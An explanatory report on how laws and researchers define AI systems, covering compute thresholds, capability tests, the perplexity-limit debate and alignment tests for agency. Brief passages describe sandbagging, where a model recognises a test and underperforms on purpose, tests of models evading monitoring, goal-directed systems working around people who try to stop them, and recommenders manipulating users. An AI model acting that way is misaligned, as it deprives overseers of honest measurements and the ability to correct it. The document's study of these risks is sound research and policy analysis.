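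Distillation is harder to deal with, because much of the relevant computation was used to train another model. A small student model that learns from a large teacher model performs better than it would after ordinary training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters and about 3 per cent of the original training compute. A company could train a teacher with 10^26 FLOP and release only a student trained with 7.2 × 10^23.

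Developers also use models to write training material for other models. For phi-4, a Microsoft model that relied unusually heavily on such synthetic data, generating the data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Other developers train reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. A good reward model can greatly affect what the language model learns, but the language model's total excludes the compute used to train the reward model.

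These totals exclude the computation used to run the finished model. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 70-billion-parameter model needs 7 × 10^13 FLOP for a 500-token answer. If it generates a million tokens of reasoning first, it needs about 2,000 times as much. It may then solve problems that it would otherwise get wrong, though its training compute is the same.

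The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rapid growth in the compute used to run deployed models would derail regulation by training compute. He was less sure about the effect of running models more during training, for example to generate reasoning for the next model to learn from. This might restore the old pattern in which more training compute produces better models, or it might let models improve each other very quickly.

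Ord's argument is strongest for models just below a threshold, because users can raise their performance beyond that of models above the threshold. It matters less for weak models. Erben and colleagues think other techniques need some minimum of pretraining to work well, so a threshold can still exclude many models that no amount of thinking time would make dangerous.

### Counting more of the pipeline

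One response is to count more of the computation behind a model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, developers applying the 10^25 threshold should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions.

| Computation | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that change the model's parameters | Yes |
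| Generating synthetic data that the developer keeps private, including data it discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training other models whose parameters become part of the new one | Yes |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models | No |
| Safety testing and experiments whose results the developer throws away | No |
| Running the finished model for users | No |

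In reinforcement learning, a model often produces many attempts at a problem and learns from only a few of them. The formula C ≈ 6ND includes only the tokens the model learns from, so it leaves out the discarded attempts. The guidelines' rule on private data addresses this by requiring a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 to count the compute used to generate all 100.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. A measure of training compute that counted only the learning would omit more than 99 per cent of the computation.

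The same rule probably covers a teacher's predictions, but not the teacher's own training. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter student learns from a 70-billion-parameter teacher that makes a prediction for each of the 15 trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter, the teacher's predictions take 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the student's total to 2.8 × 10^24. With a 405-billion-parameter teacher, the predictions alone take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 17 times as much as training the student, which puts the student over the EU's systemic risk threshold.

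The Commission's rules count compute used for distillation, but the amount depends on how the developer does it. If the large teacher model only generates a billion tokens of answers for the student to copy, it adds less than 10^21 FLOP to the student's total, which makes no practical difference. A billion tokens may still be enough to pass on a particular skill.

The guidelines are also unclear about whether a student model shares its teacher's classification when both come from the same company. They treat any further development of a model after its main pretraining run as part of the same model, and mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where a model begins and ends, so the student might share the teacher's classification. But a student often has its own large training run, and the exception for a teacher's training applies "whether or not the parent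 model coincides with the concerned model", which suggests that the student could be classified separately.

Some of the exceptions have good reasons. Having to count safety tests would give developers an incentive to run fewer. Public synthetic data is hard to tell apart from other text on the internet, and a developer may not know how much compute someone else spent on it. Counting a teacher model's entire training compute toward every student would give a tiny translation model the same total as a frontier chatbot trained from the same teacher.

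Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier proposed seven principles for this kind of accounting in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025). They aimed to prevent developers from gaming the count, avoid discouraging work that reduces risk, and get consistent results across companies and countries. These aims can conflict. Erben and colleagues warn against exempting training meant to make a model safer, because such training is often hard to distinguish from training that makes the model more capable. The Commission avoids this problem by counting safety training. It exempts tests, which leave the model unchanged.

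To keep the accounting simple, Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together take less than 20 per cent of training compute, unless the regulator asks for it. This exemption is reasonable for estimating total compute, since the total remains uncertain by about that much even after averaging the results of the two estimation methods. It is less suited to finding capable models, because the reasoning training that transformed o1 and R1-Zero would probably fall below the 20 per cent line.

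Better accounting can only add more computation to the total. An operation of pretraining would still not be equivalent to an operation of reasoning training, and nobody yet knows how to weight the two. The total would also exclude computation by users, who decide how much to use after the developer has released the model.

### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim, one of Erben's co-authors, and Leonie Koessler proposed a more modest use of training compute in a 2024 paper on compute thresholds. They argued that regulators should use it as an initial filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, but not to decide which safety measures a developer must take. Epoch AI's conclusion is similar. It still expects the most capable models to come from the developers that spend the most on compute, even if the exact total is less informative than it used to be.

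Using training compute only as a first filter, followed by testing, answers many of the objections. Flagging harmless models is acceptable if they can be cleared easily. Differences in ability between models trained with equal compute are not a serious problem if someone then tests both. Distillation and low-compute reasoning training remain a problem because they produce capable models that the filter misses and that therefore never reach the testing stage.

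The EU's system is only partly a filter. Developers can rebut the classification of a model above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it. But the duties start as soon as a model crosses 10^25 operations, before the Commission has reviewed it. California's law has no second stage that examines the model. Above 10^26 operations, the only further criterion is the developer's revenue.

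Someone also has to notice the models that a filter misses. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers report, which could reveal either a false report or a more efficient method. That would be useful, but it requires testing models below the threshold, and counting compute was attractive mainly because it let regulators avoid such tests.

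### The four test cases

The rules engine has no training compute because people wrote every rule. No definition based on training compute covers it, even if it wrongly refuses benefits to many people.

The scorecard also falls outside these definitions. Fitting seven numbers to the records of 105,000 borrowers takes less than a billion operations, even if the algorithm goes through the records 100 times. The lowest threshold is more than 100 trillion times higher. Compute tests therefore avoid the dispute over logistic regression, but they give no protection to a borrower whom the scorecard treats unfairly.

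The hiring pipeline contains a large language model that may well have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If so, the company that trained it must assess the model's systemic risks, but the employer gains no duties towards job applicants as a result. The hand-written code that sends the rejections adds no training compute. Even if the employer fine-tuned the model on its own past hiring decisions, the compute used would almost certainly be far below the one-third threshold.

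The small-model agent is the hardest case for a compute test. If it uses the 8-billion-parameter student, which was trained with 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, the model is above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, so its provider probably has to document it. The model is below the thresholds for systemic risk and for the American laws, unless a very large teacher made predictions for most of its training data. The test does not count the agent's tools, the loop that runs them, or the time the agent spends on a task. If distillation has given the agent the ability to break into a company's servers, the compute test will most likely not reveal this, and the Commission would have to find out some other way.

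## Definitions by measured capability

A compute test can miss some of the most capable models. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which would put them below the threshold in the Californian, New York and Illinois laws. A capability test avoids this problem because it depends on what a model can do, regardless of how much computation went into it. But someone has to decide what to measure and then get an honest result.

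### How a capability test works

Suppose a regulator wants to identify models that can break into computer networks. It first chooses tasks, such as 50 practice networks with known security flaws. Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation, by giving it clear instructions, suitable tools and plenty of time. Finally, the regulator sets a cut-off, such as breaking into at least 20 of the 50 networks, and developers whose models reach it have legal duties.

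The result depends heavily on how many attempts the testers allow. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into a network each time it tries, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^100 = 99.4 per cent

A customer who needs dependable software would care about the 5 per cent figure, while an attacker who can leave the model running all night would care about the 99.4 per cent figure.

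Cut-offs are hard to justify because test scores usually rank models in the right order but don't measure how far apart they are in capability. A model whose score rises from 19 networks to 20 may have been lucky, or it may have learned a technique that works on most real networks.

Tests also stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, separated language models well when researchers published it in 2020. The best model then, GPT-3, scored 43.9 per cent. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93 per cent. A law with a cut-off at 85 per cent on MMLU would have identified the most advanced models in 2023 but would have included many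 ordinary ones by 2025.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one score. It uses item response theory, a method for comparing people who sat different exams. In a simple version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If C equals D, the model should score 50 per cent. If a is 1 and C is 2 points above D, it should score 88 per cent. An algorithm finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results, so new benchmarks can replace ones that are no longer useful without changing the scale.

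### Capability in the AI Act

The EU AI Act already contains two capability tests, though in practice they rely mostly on compute. A general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a proxy for this, but says it will keep looking for other ways to assess generality that smaller companies could easily apply, and may use benchmarks in future.

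One of its examples comes close to a real capability test. A developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP to generate sound effects. The model can also produce speech, so it meets the compute indicator. But the content of its speech doesn't stay consistent even over a brief conversation, so if the model can competently generate only sound effects, it is not general-purpose.

Most cases will be less obvious, because "competently" and "a wide range" are separate requirements and a model can meet one but not the other. Suppose two models are tested on ten kinds of task. One scores 100 per cent on five of them and zero on the rest, while the other scores 50 per cent on all ten, so both average 50 per cent. The Act doesn't set a minimum score for competence, and the comparison depends on it. If the minimum is 60 per cent, the first model is competent at five kinds of task and the second at none. If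 it is 40 per cent, the first is still competent at five, but the second is competent at all ten.

One test in the EU AI Act is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51, evaluators should assess these capabilities with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks.

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk using the criteria in Annex XIII. There are seven:

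- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or substitutes for it such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations of what the model can do
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses there can use it
- the number of registered end-users.

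The benchmarks criterion is the only full test of capability in Annex XIII. It covers how many tasks the model can do without more training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and the tools it has access to. Autonomy and tools matter a great deal for agents, but the annex sets no cut-offs or weights for these measures. The Commission therefore has discretion to act on a worrying test result, and developers will find it hard to predict whether it will do so.

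### Scales of general ability

Other bodies have tried to quantify general ability. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, have nine scales for abilities such as language, problem solving, vision and social interaction. Each scale runs from level 1 to level 5, which is roughly full human ability. The OECD placed the best systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and proficiency of its mental abilities. It uses a psychological theory of human intelligence to divide these abilities into ten areas, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. The areas include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and several kinds of memory. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent in total, and GPT-5 scored a little under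 60 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing long-term memories.

Both sets of ratings predate the models that produced the mathematical results of 2026, so they are of little use for assessing current systems, though the methods remain more useful. The OECD's nine levels show where a system is strong or weak, but a law would need a further rule to turn them into a yes-or-no definition, such as requiring level 3 on at least six scales.

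The single score that Hendrycks and colleagues produce would make a poor legal threshold for dangerous models. A system that scored zero on hearing and long-term memory storage but full marks on everything else would get 80 per cent. It would not be AGI by their definition, but neither gap would stop it from attacking a power station's computers. Their definition describes a research milestone, and a regulator worried about a particular harm would do better to test for the ability that causes it.

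### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a much simpler measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

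To calculate perplexity, testers give the model a text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If p₁ to pₙ are those probabilities:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model assigns a probability of 10 per cent to "really" after "I", 50 per cent to "like" after "I really", and 20 per cent to "chocolate" after "I really like". The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.54, which gives a perplexity of about 4.6. This means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 4.6 equally likely words. A better model that assigned 80 per cent to "chocolate", with the other probabilities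 unchanged, would have a log-perplexity of 1.07 and a perplexity of 2.9.

OpenAI published its own models' scores for the first time. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the geometric mean probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.7.

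Perplexity has some advantages as the basis for a legal or voluntary limit. It does not depend on clever prompts or the choice of tools, and it saturates more slowly than exam scores do. Testers can measure it before the later stages of training. It also reflects improvements in training efficiency, which a FLOP count does not.

A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, adopted the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards required before developers pass each limit. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the piece, thought this was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The objection has some force as long as nobody has given the limits numerical values.

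### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the equivalent figures for Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He argued that a limit on pretraining loss, which is the same as log-perplexity, would have serious drawbacks. He finds it an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not reflect any reinforcement learning that follows.

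To show how much this matters, Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Faisal reports the figures.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. A safety limit needs an upper bound on a model's capabilities, but Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give only a lower bound.

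Outsiders cannot fully check these scores. According to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the organisation, Anthropic's version of the index relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and its numbers are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. But OpenAI's chart supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, although anyone who used both would have noticed a difference.

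The best independent estimate comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, which analyses 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. All had published weights, so he could measure their perplexity himself. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the public index from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent (margin of error 35 to 75 per cent) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models.

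If the result also holds for the leading companies' private models, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov points out that this might still be worthwhile. But the slowdown could be smaller, because companies would put more effort into improvements the cap doesn't cover.

Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond. They could change their training methods so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost, as the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) explains. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, even though the model could be brilliant at everything else. An inspector would spot that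 trick, but there may be subtler ones.

A cap would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also cites Anthropic's reply that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

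In practice, companies also split text into tokens differently and test on different data, so a loss of 0.8 at one company is not equivalent to a loss of 0.8 at another. OpenAI's scores come from computer code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that this had distorted the trend, because recent models train on more code. Ivanov found that the choice between code, web pages and other text made little difference to his results. He also adjusted for differences in tokenization, so a common test looks feasible if companies let someone else run it.

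These objections rule out a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had proposed perplexity "and other measurements". The two companies' positions are closer than the headlines suggested. Kaplan supports sharing loss figures and would add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. All three additions require elicitation, which measuring perplexity does not.

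### Getting an honest score

Companies usually want their models to score well because high scores attract customers, but a legal cut-off gives them a reason to want low scores on the tests used to apply it. A developer can lower a score without falsifying anything. It can allow five attempts instead of 100, leave out a useful tool, set a short time limit, or stop improving the prompt once the score is low enough. It is then hard to tell from the result whether the model or the test was weak. Researchers also worry that a model could recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which they call sandbagging.

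The usual remedy is outside testing. Kaplan suggests placing independent auditors inside AI companies to check the measurements, including those of models that the public cannot use. The auditors would need more access than a customer has. If a model refuses to write an attack program, its safeguards worked that time, but it may still be able to write one, so testers need a version that doesn't refuse. They also need enough time to try the methods that determined users will find later. Outside testing with limited access could be worse than none if a dangerous model passes.

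Even good testers will miss some of what a model can do, so a legal cut-off needs a safety margin. If a model that can break into 20 of the 50 practice networks would be dangerous, and users tend to get eight more successes out of a model than testers did, the cut-off should be 12. The drawback is that the definition will also cover some models that score 12 but will never reach 20.

No reasonable margin covers the gains from further training, though. Models with about the same loss as GPT-4o scored 15 to 22 points higher after reinforcement learning. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, so regulators would have to require a new test after a significant change and set a lower trigger than the Commission's one-third rule.

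Timing is harder to fix, because a developer can only test a model that already exists. By then someone could steal it, and the company's own staff may already be using it. Anthropic uses the system with the lowest loss on its chart internally but has not released it, so a test required only before release would come too late for the risks of internal use.

Developers can test partly trained models at intervals and stop training if the scores rise too fast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training before they use their most advanced models for AI research. Companies could take Kaplan's measurements during that wait, with less pressure to rush.

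### When a high average hides failures

More elicitation brings out a model's best work, but people who depend on a model also need to know how badly it can perform. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

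The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8 per cent, and the best scored 92.4 per cent. Among a wider group of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the weakest scored 18.6 per cent on this stricter measure, although it solved at least 98.5 per cent of the families when one success was enough.

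Part of the drop is expected, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues also picked questions on which a failure would be surprising, so their figures don't measure the error rate in everyday use. The test does show that two models with nearly the same average can differ a lot in how far a user can rely on them.

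Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. Someone who wanted to use a model to read X-rays would not see this weakness in a single average over text and pictures.

The right statistic for legal purposes depends on the risk. Regulators worried that a criminal will use a model to attack a network should look at its best result, because one success in many attempts is enough to do harm. If an employer might rely on a model to judge people, regulators should look at how often it fails and on whom. The AI Act's phrase "competently performing" could refer to either the best result or the pattern of failures.

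### The four test cases

Any definition based on general ability excludes the rules engine. It may calculate benefits perfectly, but it can't do anything else, so it would score close to zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Perplexity doesn't apply to it because it doesn't predict text.

The scorecard falls outside capability-based definitions for the same reason. Lenders measure its performance, but a capability test for loan scoring would have the same defect as the Commission's performance test for simple prediction systems, because it would exempt the inaccurate scorecards that borrowers have most reason to fear.

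The hiring pipeline contains a large language model that is almost certainly general-purpose and may have high-impact capabilities. As with a compute test, the company that trained the model bears the resulting duties. A high capability score would not show that the pipeline treats applicants fairly. It would be more useful to apply the method of Humanity's First Exam by submitting the same CV several times, with trivial changes in wording, to see whether its rank changes.

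Capability tests are most useful for the small-model agent. If testers give it its tools, let it run without a time limit and find that it can break into the practice networks, it meets the definition, however small its model is and however little compute went into it. A perplexity limit would probably miss it, because a small model can be fairly bad at predicting text and still have learned a particular skill from its teacher model.

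But somebody has to test the model first. The Commission could designate it under Annex XIII, but would need a reason to examine it rather than thousands of others. The Commission would also have to argue that a model with one dangerous skill has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, even though it may not match them in any other respect.

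## How alignment researchers decide what is an agent

A capability test can show that a system is able to break into a computer network, but not whether it pursues goals. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, worry about systems that pursue goals because such a system may reach its goal in an unforeseen way or work around people who try to stop it. They have proposed several tests to distinguish agents from other software, and a thermostat counts as an agent under some of these tests but not others.

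### Does it help to assume a goal?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people have several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. With the physical stance, they apply the laws of physics to its parts. With the design stance, they assume that it works as its makers designed it. With the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent and ask what it would do, given its beliefs and desires. Dennett thought it makes sense to say that something has goals to the extent that this helps to predict its behaviour. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so physics predicts its path better. A chess computer's moves are much easier to predict by assuming that it wants to win than by tracing the current through its circuits.

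Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. An observer compares two hypotheses about a system. Under the device hypothesis, it follows a rule that links inputs directly to outputs. Under the agent hypothesis, it usually picks whichever action best serves some goal. If the observer starts out thinking that both are equally likely, then by Bayes' rule:

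P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent hypothesis, and D is its probability under the device hypothesis. Each is an average over many possible goals or rules, and simple ones can have more weight. In one version, a rule that takes L bits to write down has a weight of 2^(−L).

A thermostat might follow the rule "if the room is colder than the setting, turn on the heating", or it might have the goal "keep the room close to the setting". Suppose each description takes 20 bits and only these two predict every action correctly. A, the weight for the goal, and D, the weight for the rule, are then both 2^(−20), so the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 50 per cent. Watching it for another year would not change this, because both hypotheses predict the same actions. If the rule were three bits shorter than the goal, the probability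 would be 1 / (1 + 2^3), or 11 per cent. Orseau and colleagues say the thermostat is on a "knife edge" because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

Replacing the thermostat's heater with a cooler could show whether it is more likely to be an agent or a device with a fixed rule. In a cold room, an agent that knew about the change would leave the cooler off, but a device with a fixed rule would turn it on. If the predicted action has a probability of 99 per cent under each hypothesis and the thermostat turns on the cooler, the probability that it is an agent falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

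Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, the method strongly favoured the device hypothesis. When it went straight to a balloon, the method gave a probability of about 99.9 per cent that it was an agent. The probability was still close to 100 per cent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. For random moves, it was 8 per cent. The experimenters could choose the triangle's moves, so the method detects signs of a goal in behaviour without showing whose goal it is.

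A system can pass this test without planning. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that can choose strong moves without looking ahead. The network passes because describing it as an agent ("it wants to win at Go") is much shorter than describing it as a device, which would mean listing a vast number of parameters.

The result also depends on which rules the observer allows. If a rule can be any computer program, it can include a planner, so the device hypothesis can account for any agent's behavior with a limited increase in length. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting computing time as well as length, which gives less weight to rules that contain planners. They accept that the probability is subjective, since observers with different background knowledge will weigh rules and goals differently.

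Researchers have also proposed formal versions of Dennett's idea that don't compare predictions. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) checks whether a system's physical workings are consistent with those of a rational agent that has beliefs and a goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) develops a related framework that can also describe some agents with limited reasoning ability.

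The main objection to Orseau and colleagues' test is that it is based only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping water, so the test might classify it as an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection and proposes a test that does not classify the rock as an agent.

### Would it adapt if its actions had different effects?

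Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that links what a system observes to what it does. A rock in a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Suppose a robot always presses the right-hand of two buttons. That button lights a lamp 90 per cent of the time, and the left button does so 10 per cent of the time. When the lamp is lit, a charger comes on. Watching the robot doesn't reveal whether it has a goal, because "it always presses right" is as short as any description of a goal. To find out, researchers have to change the set-up and give the robot enough trials to discover the change.

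| Change to the set-up | Robot that wants to charge | Robot that wants the lamp lit | Robot with a stuck arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the buttons' wiring | Switches to the left button | Switches to the left button | Keeps pressing right |
| Disconnect the charger from the lamp, then swap the wiring | Has no reason to switch | Switches to the left button | Keeps pressing right |
| Disconnect both buttons, then change how the charger works | Has no reason to switch | Has no reason to switch | Keeps pressing right |

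Swapping the wiring shows which robots adapt. Disconnecting the charger shows whether the lamp is a robot's goal in itself or only a means of charging. Disconnecting the buttons is a check, because if a robot still reacted to changes in the charger, the reason could not be anything its actions would achieve. Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments of this type correctly identify the decision-makers and their goals, but only under strong assumptions, including that every agent chooses the best available policy.

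Suppose developers use reinforcement learning to train a robot to press the right button, and then freeze its parameters. If someone then swaps the buttons' wiring, the robot keeps pressing right, so it fails the test for agency. But if the wiring had been different during training, the same process would have produced a robot that pressed left. The training process and the robot together therefore count as an agent, though the frozen policy alone does not. Similarly, a thermostat would not adapt to a heater that cools, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known this. Kenton and colleagues think this shows that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

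This would be awkward in a law, because customers buy the frozen robot, and it can do as much harm as one that is still learning. A rule that covered only agents would not cover the frozen robot unless the rule also took into account how the developers made it.

Language models complicate the example further, because a model with frozen parameters can still change its behaviour. If its instructions include a note that someone has swapped the buttons, or its memory contains ten failed attempts, it may press left without retraining. Kenton and colleagues say only that trained policies "in general" fail their test, which allows for such exceptions.

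The test is useful in safety analysis. One proposal to stop recommendation systems from manipulating users is to reward the systems for the clicks a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people's opinions responded differently to recommendations, the model's predictions would change, and so would the system's choices. By the causal test, the system may still be trying to influence its users' opinions.

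MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the test depends on how researchers draw the situation. Kenton and colleagues distinguish ordinary facts, such as which button the robot pressed, from "mechanisms", such as the wiring, but they don't define what makes something a mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues draw a simple case, a mouse looking for cheese, both with and without mechanisms. The test finds an agent in one drawing but not in the other, although both drawings describe essentially the same mouse. The same difficulty arises with the language model, because its designers could treat the wiring either as a mechanism or as one more fact in its instructions.

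### Is it searching for the best option?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal workings, not its behaviour. An optimizer is a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, training optimises a neural network, but the trained network need not optimise anything.

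Two programs could steer a robot around a warehouse floor of 100 squares. One searches possible routes to the target and chooses the shortest. The other is a lookup table in which programmers have recorded the move that the search program would make for each of the 9,900 combinations of starting square and target. The robot behaves identically with either program, so a purely behavioural test cannot distinguish them. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, only the search program is an optimizer.

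The difference matters when conditions change. If workers move a shelf and update the map, the search program finds a new route, while the table may send the robot into the shelf. Programmers could add entries for other layouts, but if each square can be free or blocked, there are about 10^30 layouts. No table could hold them all, so a system that copes with that much variety must compute its answers in some way.

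Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks therefore encourage training to produce optimizers. In their simplified model, the effort that goes into choosing good actions in each kind of situation is:

(P − f) / N + x

P is the total training effort, N is the number of situations that need different behaviour, x is how much searching the finished system does in each situation, and f is the training effort needed to give it that ability. A system that searches gets (P − f)/N + x in each situation, and a system without search gets P/N. If P is 1,000, f is 100 and x is 10, both systems get 100 when there are 10 situations. With 100 situations, the system that searches gets 19 and the other gets 10. The model leaves out any learning that carries over from one situation to another, so it probably exaggerates the advantage of search.

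These researchers care about internal search because a system might learn a different objective from the one its developers intended. If all the doors in its training mazes are red, a system that seems to look for doors may be looking for red things. In a building with blue doors, it could then search competently for red objects instead of doors.

The definition is hard to apply. Hubinger and colleagues admit that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the dangers they describe. In 2019 they also expected the phenomenon mainly in systems more advanced than any at the time.

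Language models now show some signs of internal planning. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin et al., 2025) found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task, and that models keep information about correct continuations they don't use. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can learn to search a network of connected points if they train on suitable worked examples. A k-layer design can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 9 steps with 6 layers and 129 with 10.

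This is evidence that language models can plan, but not that any particular model is an optimizer. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes internal signals that contain information about future text from signals that affect what the model writes. To find the second kind, researchers replace a signal with one from a different run and check whether the output changes. A signal that passes this check may hold a plan even if the model never compared several options against an objective, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires.

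Other researchers examine how a system works internally and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that systems based on optimisation cannot be true agents because they cannot respond to norms. A recording of a witness produces the same words, but only the witness has a duty to tell the truth. The paper adds that these systems' imitation of agency breaks down in new situations, under attack or when objectives conflict. This weakens its case against judging systems by their behaviour, since anyone could look for such breakdowns without knowing how the system works.

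### How much of an agent is it?

Many researchers treat agency as a matter of degree. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces this idea to Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who described a weak notion of agency and a stronger one in 1995. The weak notion includes autonomy and taking the initiative, and the stronger one adds human-like properties such as belief and intention.

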